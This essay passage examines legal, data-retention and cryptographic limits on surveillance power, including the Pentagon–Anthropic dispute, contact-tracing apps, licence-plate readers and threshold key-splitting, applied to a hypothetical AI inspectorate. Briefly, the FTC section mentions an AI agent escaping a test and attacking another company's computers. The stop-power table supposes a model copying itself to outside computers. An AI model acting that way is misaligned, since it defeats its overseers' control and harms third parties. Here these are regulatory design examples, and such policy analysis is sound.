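These figures can't establish that the new rules caused the drop after 2012. Authorisations had already fallen by about 40% between 2008–09 and 2012–13, and the new rules covered only the last five months of that period. Newspapers had been mocking councils over cases like Poole since 2008, and central government cut council budgets heavily from 2010. The totals also include the Department for Work and Pensions, which investigated benefit fraud, used surveillance heavily and did not need a magistrate's approval. From 2014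 the department also took over benefit-fraud investigations from councils.

Some surveillance may have continued without appearing in the statistics. RIPA protects officials who obtain an authorisation, but it doesn't make all other surveillance illegal. A council could still watch someone over a matter below the threshold and accept the risk of a human rights claim. A year-by-year comparison of councils with the Department for Work and Pensions would be a better test, since only councils faced the new approval rule. I suspect the rules had a real effect, mainly by making trivial cases not worth the paperwork.

 

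### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military on terms that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted terms that allowed "all lawful uses". On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the restrictions. The first measure would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second would treat it as essential to national security.

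Anthropic publicly refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the designation and that no military contractor could do business with the company. The four-page memo that set out the government's case is dated March 2, the next working day. Hegseth's formal designations, dated March 3, relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two separate courts.

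Congress passed what is now section 3252 of the military procurement code in 2010 to protect military computer systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before using the power, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

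The Pentagon argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic because the company trains each new version of Claude and might train it to refuse work the company disliked. It also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defended the designation, arguing that the military can't base its plans on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic answered that its restrictions were open contract terms, that it could neither see nor alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government was punishing it for speaking in public.

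On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by insisting on a contract term. The procedure was also defective because Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, had written the risk assessment, and the notices to Congress did not discuss any alternatives.

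Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memo cited against it its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

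Officials had supplied most of this evidence themselves. If Hegseth had posted nothing and waited six weeks for a longer memo, Lin would have had much less of it.

### Same events, broader statute

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissenting.

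The 2018 act has a wider definition of risk. According to the summary of the opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and requires no bad motive on the company's part. The majority thought Anthropic met this definition because it shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. They rejected the free-speech claim because they thought the Pentagon had acted over the refused contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

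Henderson thought "manipulate", listed alongside words like "sabotage", should cover only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements described different threats.

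The wording also affects how easily anyone can prove a bad motive. Under a broad definition, an official can nearly always point to something lawful, such as a refused contract term, that would have justified the decision anyway. A narrow definition rules out many of those explanations. The Pentagon has a reasonable concern, since nobody can fully inspect a model for hidden behaviour. But it could have stopped buying Claude under ordinary procurement rules, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

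The designation under the 2018 act remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

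### Consumer law and AI safety

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

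The FTC's main power covers "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On one reading, these demands are ordinary enforcement, because AI companies sell to the public and make promises about safety, and a false promise is deceptive whatever the product. The FTC has also moved into new fields before. In 2015 an appeals court let it pursue the hotel group Wyndham over weak data security, even though Congress had never given it a general cybersecurity mandate.

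On the other reading, the FTC is becoming an AI safety regulator without Congress having decided that it should. Since 1994, the law has allowed the FTC to call a practice unfair only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. An AI agent that escapes a test and attacks another company's computers is a serious safety failure, but it may not injure the developer's customers. An FTC investigation can also be costly even if it never leads to a charge.

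Trump had publicly attacked Anthropic eight months earlier, which is some reason to ask about the FTC's motive. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. But the FTC's interest in OpenAI and other companies makes a simple grudge against Anthropic less likely.

It is normal consumer protection for the FTC to quote a safety promise from a company's website and request the evidence behind it. Demanding every internal record of a model misbehaving, with no link to a promise or an injured customer, would look much more like mission creep.

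### Approval without an order

All of these limits depend on an official using a legal power and leaving some record of it. In July 2026, Anthropic reportedly obtained federal sign-off before widening access to one of its models. If officials required the sign-off under export controls, a court could at least ask whether export law allowed that requirement. If the sign-off was only an understanding between the company and the government, there may be no order for a court to review.

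Nobody can check an informal request against a mandate or a threshold. A company that depends on officials for contracts and export decisions has good reason to agree and little reason to sue, and outsiders may never hear about the request. Informal requests can still be sensible, because officials may know about a real vulnerability and a phone call is faster than a hearing. But a request made for a bad reason would look much the same from outside.

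Courts can sometimes review informal pressure from officials. Lin treated Hegseth's post on X as a reviewable order because it announced a final decision and told contractors to comply at once. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that regulators may not coerce private companies into cutting ties with a group to punish its speech. In both cases, a plaintiff was willing to sue and there was evidence of what officials had said. The inspectorate's law could make such evidence easier to find by requiring staff to put any request for a delay in writing within a day, and to name the legal power behind it or state that there is none.

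### Two versions of a stop power

A broad clause for the example inspectorate might read: "The director may order any training run to stop if the director considers this necessary for public safety or national security."

A narrow legal power would take longer to write: "The inspectorate may stop a registered run for up to 14 days if test results or inspection records show that the run is likely to produce a model that could substantially help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and if no milder measure would prevent this. A judge must approve the order in advance or, in an emergency, within 48 hours. The inspectorate may not use this power because of a developer's public statements or its choice of contracts."

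| Situation | Broad clause | Narrow clause |
|---|---|---|
| Tests suggest that the model could help design a dangerous virus | The director can stop the run indefinitely | The inspectorate can stop it for 14 days if a judge agrees |
| The developer refuses a military contract | The director can call the refusal a security risk and stop the run | The inspectorate has no power to stop it |
| The developer leaves half its chips off the register | The director can stop the run | The inspectorate needs evidence of danger, or a separate power to fine the company |
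| The model copies itself to outside computers, with no sign that it could help with an attack | The director can stop the run | The inspectorate probably has to wait for new legislation |

The broad clause is easy to misuse largely because of the phrase "the director considers". A judge would mostly ask whether the director held that belief and had some rational basis for it, and a company would then have to prove a hidden motive. Under the narrow clause, the judge can ask for the test results. The closing ban on punishing speech is worth having, but it probably protects developers less than the evidence requirement does, because they would still need to prove why the inspectorate acted.

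The last row of the table shows a drawback of listing dangers in advance. AI developers keep finding kinds of failure that nobody had listed, and an inspectorate that can't act on a new one is not doing its job. Legislators could let the inspectorate stop a run for 72 hours over an unlisted danger as serious as the listed ones, provided it sends a judge a written explanation on the first day. They would need to limit this emergency power to one use per run, or a director could keep renewing the stop for months.

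## Collecting and keeping less data

Somebody has to apply the legal limits described so far, and a determined superior can replace that person. Missing data is harder to get around. If the example inspectorate never records who rents small numbers of chips, no later director or minister can get a list of those renters from it. The same is true if it made a list but deleted it, provided it also deleted the backups and never sent anyone a copy.

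The inspectorate can collect fewer details to begin with, or set a short retention period, which is how long it keeps a record before deleting it. When records arrive at a steady rate, the number it holds is easy to work out:

records held = records arriving per day × retention period in days

Suppose a city's cameras scan one million licence plates a day. If the police keep each scan for 30 days, they hold 30 million scans at any moment, but if they delete each scan after three minutes, they hold about 2,083. For a commuter who passes four cameras a day, the 30-day archive contains about 120 sightings, enough to show where she works and which nights she spends away from home. With deletion after three minutes, the police rarely hold more than one sighting of her.

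A new police chief may be able to lengthen the retention period in a day, but the larger archive then takes 30 days to fill, and scans that were already deleted stay deleted. By contrast, lifting a limit on what the data can be used for opens the whole archive at once.

### Contact-tracing apps

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments built contact-tracing apps with similar promises of privacy, but only some of the designs let officials recover names and contacts.

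Singapore's contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, recorded which phones had been near each other. Phones deleted these records after 25 days, and the records reached a government server only if the user sent them, according to Smart Nation, the government's digital programme. Authorised officials could decrypt the records. The minister in charge had promised that the data would be used only to contain Covid-19, but in January 2021 the authorities disclosed that police had used it in a murder investigation. Fortune (2021) reported that the government issued a rare apology and then began putting police access into law.

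The police had relied on their general power to demand data from anyone. A minister of state told parliament that they had asked for TraceTogether data once and learned nothing useful because the suspect's phone didn't have the app (Tan, 2021, in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). The new law limited police access to seven categories of serious offence and overrode other statutes, much as the German toll law did. By April 2022 the police had made no further requests, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022).

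The government deleted the remaining contact-tracing data by February 1, 2024, except for the data from the murder case. Police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction, according to the digital ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (MDDI, 2024). The only records that police took for another purpose are therefore the ones that remain. Techgoondu (2024), a technology site, argued for an audit of the deletion because wiping data from servers is more complicated than deleting a file on a personal computer.

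For COVID-19 contact tracing, German restaurants first collected guests' contact details on paper and kept them for up to a month. Niedernhuber (2020), in *Die Verwendung von Corona-Gästelisten zur Strafverfolgung*, found growing reports of police using these lists and argued that this violated the constitution. Lawmakers then amended the infection-protection act so that contact data could be used only for contact tracing. Many venues moved to Luca, an app that stored encrypted check-ins, which could be decrypted only if both the venue and the local health office consented.

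In November 2021 a man suffered fatal head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz. Police and prosecutors asked the health office for guests' details from the Luca contact-tracing app, and the office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to unlock them (Murphy, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, 2022). Police contacted 21 people. The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings and complained that the authorities either didn't know the law or had ignored it (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022). The authorities admitted that the transfer was unlawful, and the prosecutors promised not to use the data further. Luca's developer said that it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them (DW, *German police under fire for misuse of COVID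 app*, 2022). A clear purpose rule and a two-party lock both failed to protect the guests' names, which police could obtain only because the app had stored them.

Australia's COVIDSafe app also had a central data store, with criminal penalties for using the data for anything but contact tracing. Intelligence agencies nevertheless picked up some of the data while lawfully collecting other data. This could happen, for example, when they carried out a warrant (iTnews, *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*). The inspector-general who oversees the agencies found no evidence that they had decrypted, accessed or used the app data, and planned inspections to check that they deleted it (Falk, 2020, *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2020*). The law allowed such incidental collection, so it was not a breach. A later review, published by the privacy regulator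 OAIC, reached the same conclusion for the period to May 2022.

Google and Apple designed a system that gave officials much less data to find. Each phone broadcasts a random code over Bluetooth, changes it every 10 to 20 minutes, and stores the codes it receives for about two weeks. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the keys that generated their codes. Other phones download these keys and check for a match themselves, so the server never receives a record of who met whom. TraceTogether also kept its records on phones at first, but Singaporean officials could turn its codes back into names. After the Mainz case, 9to5Mac (2022) pointed out that police could not have used the Google and Apple system in that way because it doesn't track locations.

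This design deprived epidemiologists of useful data. Health offices could not use it to map chains of infection, spot a nightclub where fifty people had been infected, or phone contacts to check that they were isolating. They even had difficulty telling how many people had received a warning. But the apps could still slow the epidemic. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the app for England and Wales, which used the Google and Apple system, had prevented roughly 284,000 to 594,000 cases in its first three months. They relied partly on anonymous counts that the phones sent back.

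Central storage did not always help much either. One German health office used Luca data to warn roughly 6,000 people, mostly visitors to nightclubs and similar events, according to a reply published by FragDenStaat (2021), a freedom-of-information site. German health offices were making about 1,100 Luca queries a day by the end of June 2021, but the government of Hesse told the state parliament (Hessischer Landtag) that this figure was not enough to tell whether the queries had helped to find clusters. Australia's health minister said in 2022 that COVIDSafe had found only two infections that human tracers had missed.

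This comparison is far from a clean experiment, because governments chose their own designs, and those already more worried about privacy may have been more likely to choose the minimal one and to restrain their police. The only known misuse is one request in Singapore and one in Mainz, too few to calculate a rate. Germany offers a closer comparison, because Luca ran alongside the official Corona-Warn-App, which used the Google and Apple system. The same police forces dealt with both apps and are known to have obtained data only from Luca. But Luca held names and venues, which detectives want, so the difference reflects what the apps recorded as well as where they stored it.

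### Licence plates and immigration searches

Police licence plate readers record the plate, place and time, and newer ones also record the car's make, model and colour, according to the Policing Project's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2024). New Hampshire banned these readers in 2007, then let police use them from 2016 under one of the strictest deletion rules anywhere. The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* requires police to permanently destroy each scan within three minutes. They may keep a scan until the end of a court case if it led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or if it identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted alert.

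The rule has survived one attempt to loosen it. The New Hampshire General Court's *SB428 (2024) Detail* (2024) records a bill that would have raised the limit from three minutes to 180 days. At a steady scanning rate, that would mean holding 86,400 times as many scans. Senators sent the bill for further study. The law containing the three-minute rule was due to lapse on January 1, 2027, but the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1059* (2026), which the governor signed on May 28, 2026, cancelled the repeal.

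Elsewhere, most of the controversy concerns Flock Safety, the largest supplier. It keeps data for 30 days by default, though customers can choose a different period. Police departments can share their cameras' data with one another, which lets an officer search thousands of networks at once. Departments also decide how long to keep search results, so a record of a sighting can last years beyond the 30 days.

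The University of Washington Center for Human Rights obtained Flock's search logs from police departments in Washington state, where the law restricts help with civil immigration enforcement. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) found that at least eight agencies shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol during 2025. The Border Patrol also searched the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. Its agents gave reasons such as "money laundering", "immigration" and "investigation". In a few cases, local officers ran searches on behalf of federal immigration agencies. The logs also included a search by a Texas sheriff's office for a woman who had had an abortion.

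Illinois bars police from sharing license plate data for immigration enforcement or for investigations of out-of-state abortions. In August 2025 the state's audit of 12 police agencies found that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, access to Illinois data (WAND). The state official in charge did not say that the searches concerned immigration (MCAC's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*). Flock paused its federal pilot programmes. A second Illinois finding involved a Motorola system, so the problem is not limited to Flock (Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*).

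Findings from 2026 on police use of Flock's license plate readers are mixed. S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against surveillance, found that New York police had searched Flock on behalf of ICE, entering reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative)". San Francisco's police found 299 improper searches on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies in about a year, or 0.005% of all searches, which implies a total of about six million. The department did not identify ICE or its parent department among the requesters (KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*). An audit in Pasadena, California, found no misuse (Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026)), and an auditor in Minnesota concluded that West Saint Paul's police had followed state law (Hilton (2026), in *West Saint Paul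 Police Department 2026 Flock ALPR Audit Executive Summary*).

An auditor who relies on the reasons officers enter for their searches will miss misuse logged as "investigation", so clean results deserve some suspicion. Some cooperation with ICE is also legal. Giaritelli (2026) reports in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* that police in more than 2,300 departments assist ICE, which can include sharing Flock data.

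Under a three-minute retention limit, most of the searches for past movements would have found nothing. The limit would not stop live matching, in which cameras instantly compare each plate with a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*). If immigration officers can add cars to that list, three minutes is plenty of time to send an alert. Only limits on the hotlist would protect people from live matching.

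The rule also limits investigations. New Hampshire's law lets police use readers to identify "vehicles in the vicinity of a recent crime", but a detective who hears about a shooting an hour later can't check the scans from the scene because they have already been deleted.

### Gun records without a registry

American gun law instead lets the records exist but keeps them scattered. Section 926(a) of the federal criminal code prohibits the government from setting up any system to register guns, gun owners or gun sales, though the courts and Congress have recognised exceptions (Small Arms Review). A separate clause in spending laws bars the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) from using its funds to centralise dealers' records.

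Police can still trace a gun found at a crime scene by sending its make, model and serial number to the ATF's National Tracing Center. Staff there ask the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the gun, then ask the wholesaler which dealer bought it, and the dealer looks up the customer in its own files. Some companies let the centre search their records electronically. A trace therefore leads from a gun to its first retail buyer, but ATF staff can't enter a person's name and get a list of their guns.

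Dealers that close down must send their records to the ATF within 30 days. The ATF stores these as images that staff cannot search by text. In 2021 it told Congress that it held about 920 million such records, most of them digitised. Gun-rights groups say this collection could become a gun registry. Their concern is reasonable, because modern software could probably make the images searchable without the ATF collecting any new records.

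*Firearms Data* (2016), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 25 firearms data systems at the ATF, 16 of which contained information about retail buyers. The auditors examined four systems used in tracing and found that two broke the rules. In one, the ATF had kept data from closed dealers on a single server, in breach of the spending restriction. It converted that data to images in March 2016, according to a letter from Senator Grassley. In the other, a record of people who bought several handguns within a few days, the ATF had kept more than 10,000 names past the two-year limit set by its own policy (*GAO Report Says ATF Recordkeeping Broke Law*, in the gun-rights magazine America's 1st Freedom). The ATF fixed both problems during the audit.

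An earlier GAO audit, in 1996, had found that the ATF was complying in both systems it reviewed. The later breaches look more like mission creep than a secret plan to register gun owners, since central storage is convenient and deleting records is tedious and easily neglected. Grassley complained that the later audit covered only four of the 16 systems, so its findings don't show whether the other 12 complied.

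The ban on a central gun registry slows investigators down. Staff can usually finish an urgent trace within about a day, but a routine one can take a week or more, and if the dealer has closed, they may have to page through images of its records by hand. Some questions have no quick answer, such as which guns a man owns when a court has just ordered him to give them up. A central registry would let investigators answer that question faster if it also covered private resales, but it would be the list of owners that Congress set out to prevent.

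### Which records an AI overseer needs

For the inspectorate's main register, leaving out details protects more than deleting entries early. The number of records is a poor measure of the register's risk. If developers register 200 large training runs a year and the inspectorate keeps entries for five years, it holds 1,000 entries, which anyone could copy in seconds. Early deletion also wouldn't remove the most sensitive entries, because those are this month's and safety staff still need them.

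Customer records are different because cloud companies serve so many people. A company that reported the daily computing use of each of its 10,000 business customers would send 3.65 million records a year. If it reported only customers who crossed a threshold, it might send a few hundred. Most of the extra records would never help anyone find a dangerous training run.

Cloud companies could do this filtering mostly with data they already have. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that billing information and basic technical records can probably show whether a job is large-scale training and how much computing power it has used. Checking what data went into a model, or whether a developer ran a particular safety test, was not possible at the time without direct access to the customer's code and data. So the inspectorate can usually leave the raw logs with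 the cloud company, but it needs more direct access to verify a safety test.

A retention schedule might look like this. The periods are rough judgements, since no AI overseer has yet run such a system long enough to test them.

| Record | What the inspectorate keeps | For how long | What stays elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Developer, site, dates and approximate computing power | Until five years after the model's withdrawal | Detailed job logs, with the cloud company |
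| Customers | Names of those who crossed the threshold | One year after they last crossed it | Everyone else's billing records |
| Incidents | The full report, without personal names once the case closes | Ten years | Conversations and code unrelated to the incident |
| Model tests | Results, and a fingerprint of the full test file | Until five years after the model's withdrawal | Prompts, answers and scoring code, with the developer |
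| Staff searches | Who looked at which entry, when and why | Ten years | A duplicate log, with an outside auditor |

Incident reports are hard to trim in advance because an investigator may not know for years which detail mattered, and two minor failures at different companies may turn out to have the same cause. Keeping the reports for a long time seems justified, although it also makes them the most tempting records for a prosecutor or a rival company's lawyer.

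Early deletion can also conflict with later audits. If a model causes harm in 2030, investigators will want to know what its developer found in testing in 2027, and a strict deletion rule could destroy any evidence of negligence. It could also help dishonest officials. If the director looked up a company's training plans for a friend, and the inspectorate then deleted both the plans and the record of the search, nobody could prove what the director had done.

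New Hampshire requires police to destroy ordinary plate scans within minutes but to log every inquiry into the scans they keep, and the attorney general can audit those logs. An inspectorate could similarly delete data about companies early and keep records of its own staff's behaviour for much longer. Search logs can also leak information. Flock's, for example, include the plate numbers that officers searched for. The inspectorate's log should refer to entries by number, so that it reveals less after the entries are deleted.

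The law would also need a way to pause deletion when a court case or an investigation begins. The pause should cover only named records and end on a set date. Otherwise, an official could keep all the data permanently by announcing an investigation broad enough to cover it.

### Keeping a fingerprint instead of the file

A cryptographic fingerprint, usually called a hash, eases the conflict between early deletion and later audits by letting the inspectorate check that an old file is unchanged without having stored a copy. A standard algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even a comma gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

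For a safety test, the procedure would run like this:

1. The developer finishes the test and computes a fingerprint of the full file, including prompts, answers and scores.
2. It sends the inspectorate the fingerprint and a short summary, and keeps the file.
3. The inspectorate records the date.
4. If it needs the file three years later, it asks for it, computes the fingerprint again and compares the two.

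A match shows that the developer has not altered the file since the date of the record, but not that the developer reported the results honestly. A developer could invent the results before computing the fingerprint, or run ten tests and submit only the best one. Inspectors can make this harder by watching some tests in person and requiring developers to announce each test before it starts.

Short or predictable records need extra protection. If a file contains only the number of chips a run used, from one to a million, an official could compute all million possible fingerprints in about a second and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, and keeping that number secret until it hands over the file.

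Developers can also combine many fingerprints into one. A program pairs up the fingerprints of a million test conversations, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until a single string remains. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, this takes 20 rounds. To prove later that a conversation was part of the test, the developer hands over that conversation and 20 other fingerprints totaling 640 bytes. The inspectorate learns nothing about the other 999,999 conversations. More advanced proofs use similar fingerprints to show that a developer followed a rule, so the developer doesn't have to hand over any files.

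An inspectorate that keeps only fingerprints of files can't search them for suspicious patterns, so its staff have to know which file to ask for. This limit also protects against misuse, because a new director who wants old test files for some other purpose has to ask the developer, who can object in court. The protection is weaker if the developer would rather please the government, or if the files contain secrets of customers who never hear about the request.

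Fingerprints also leave the developer in control of the evidence. If the file disappears, the fingerprint proves only that some file once existed. The law could require developers to keep each file for a fixed period. A missing file would then be a violation, with a penalty larger than whatever the developer might gain by losing it.

That would not help much when a company goes out of business, which is how the ATF acquired hundreds of millions of records from closed gun dealers. AI companies will fail too, so a law could require each developer to choose an independent archive in advance and store encrypted copies of its files there. The files would then not pass to the inspectorate by default when the developer closes.

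## Requiring several parties to approve

Even an inspectorate that keeps little data has to open some of it, and somebody has to decide when. In the tax case, Treasury officials who disliked one reviewer's answer only had to find someone else who would approve. Threshold approval is meant to prevent this by requiring the consent of at least k of n separate parties. Under a "3 of 5" rule, for example, any three of the five parties can approve access.

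### Splitting a key

An official can ignore a law that requires three signatures, but cryptography can make an action impossible unless enough key holders cooperate. For example, the inspectorate could encrypt its register and divide the key among several parties, so that nobody has the whole key. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key into n pieces so that any k of them rebuild it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. Padlocks are impractical for this, because a cabinet that any six of eleven scientists can open, but no five can, needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

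For a threshold of two, Shamir's method needs only a straight line. Say the secret key is the number 7:

1. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, which gives the line y = 7 + 5x.
2. Three holders each receive one point on the line: (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22).
3. The first and third holders later combine their points. Between them y rises by 10 while x rises by 2, so the slope is 5.
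4. They follow the line back to x = 0 and get 12 − 5 = 7, the key.

A single holder cannot work out the key, because infinitely many lines pass through one point and they cross x = 0 at different heights. A threshold of three uses a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds use curves of higher degree. Real systems also replace each number with its remainder after division by a large prime, so that every possible key is equally likely given what a single holder knows.

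Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. If signing takes three pieces of the key and each executive holds one, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. But he also noted that a company could give its president three pieces, and the president could then sign without anyone else's approval.

The basic scheme is vulnerable when the holders combine their pieces, because some device then briefly contains the whole key. Anyone who has tampered with that device can copy the key and use it without the holders' consent. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder uses their piece to compute a partial signature on a particular document, and software combines k of these into an ordinary signature. Nobody assembles the key, so the holders can approve one document and refuse the next. Similar methods exist for decrypting files, and any change to the rules that AI chips enforce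 could also require signatures from several parties.

Organisations used the same idea long before computers. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks often split the combination of a vault between two employees. These arrangements depend on guards and habits, and a manager who gets both halves of the combination can open the vault alone.

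### The arithmetic of consent

Suppose each of n holders would agree to an improper request with probability p, and each decides independently. The chance that at least k of them agree is:

chance of misuse = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), added up from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. For a 3-of-5 rule with p = 0.1, the three terms are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about a 0.9% chance of misuse, compared with 10% for one official acting alone.

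Holders also make mistakes in the other direction. They may be asleep, overcautious or badly briefed. If each withholds consent from a proper request with probability 0.1, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

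Requiring everyone to agree blocks two proper requests in five, even though it looks like the safest choice. Shamir warned that giving each member a veto can "paralyze the activities of the group".

Nobody knows p for real officials, but the exact value of p matters less than the assumption that the holders act independently. If one minister appoints three of the five holders and can tell them how to vote, the 3-of-5 rule gives no protection against that minister. If the minister would abuse the power with probability 0.1, abuse will succeed at least 10% of the time, nearly twelve times the figure in the table. Holders' decisions can also be correlated without anyone giving orders, for instance if all five rely on the same analyst's summary.

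Adding reviewers makes approval easier when one yes is enough and the requester can choose whom to ask. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of agreeing, an official who may try five in turn has a 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, chance of getting approval. This is roughly what went wrong at the IRS.

Vacancies can also block proper requests. If two of five holders resign and nobody replaces them, a 3-of-5 rule becomes 3 of 3, and the share of proper requests that fail rises from 0.9% to 27%. A government could deliberately weaken an inspectorate by not filling vacancies.

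### Opening the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, a chain of digital signatures has let computers check that nobody has forged the answers, and the chain starts from a single key at the top, or root, of the system. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of this key at two sites, in Virginia and California. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the volunteers who take part in using the key, describes the arrangements. The key sits inside tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect interference.

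ICANN's staff can't switch these devices on alone. Each site has seven outside volunteers called crypto officers, and at least three must attend each of the year's four ceremonies, according to slides by Ondřej Filip, himself a crypto officer. ICANN records every ceremony on video. Each attending officer brings a key that opens a deposit box containing a smart card, and it takes three of the seven cards to activate a device. Each box also has a second lock, and the ceremony administrator keeps its key, according to the hosting company Stackscale. Seven more volunteers hold pieces of a recovery key in case the normal cards and devices fail, as a speaker explained at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (2021).

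These holders are fairly independent. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, a public list kept by the ICANN unit that runs the root, gives their names, countries and years of service. One recovery holder, in Trinidad and Tobago, has served since 2010. A single employer or government would struggle to control three officers at one site. Under *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the officers also act as witnesses who attest to the wider internet community that the ceremony was conducted properly.

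But ICANN selects the volunteers, and the cards stay in its building. In February 2020 a safe at the California site jammed, and a locksmith drilled it open. Two months later, because of the pandemic, officers sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. These decisions were sensible and made in public, but they show that the physical locks depend on ICANN's willingness to respect them.

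No officer is known to have refused to take part because they suspected misuse, and the key is not known to have been misused. The ceremonies are routine, and everyone in the room wants the same result. They also don't cover the daily signing of the root's contents, which the company Verisign does with a second key that the ceremonies authorise months ahead. So we can't tell how the officers would respond if a government demanded a harmful signature. We do know that a 3-of-7 rule with volunteers from several countries can operate for more than fifteen years without stalling.

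### Two keys under one president

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt phone calls strongly but let agencies with a lawful wiretap listen in. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government planned to split into two halves that were useless separately. Two "escrow agents" would each hold one half and release it for an authorised wiretap.

One agent was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and the other was a division of the Treasury. The president appoints the heads of both departments and can dismiss them. Formally, this was a 2-of-2 rule, with a 1% chance of misuse under the assumptions above, but it offered little more protection than a single approver against a president determined to listen to an opponent's calls.

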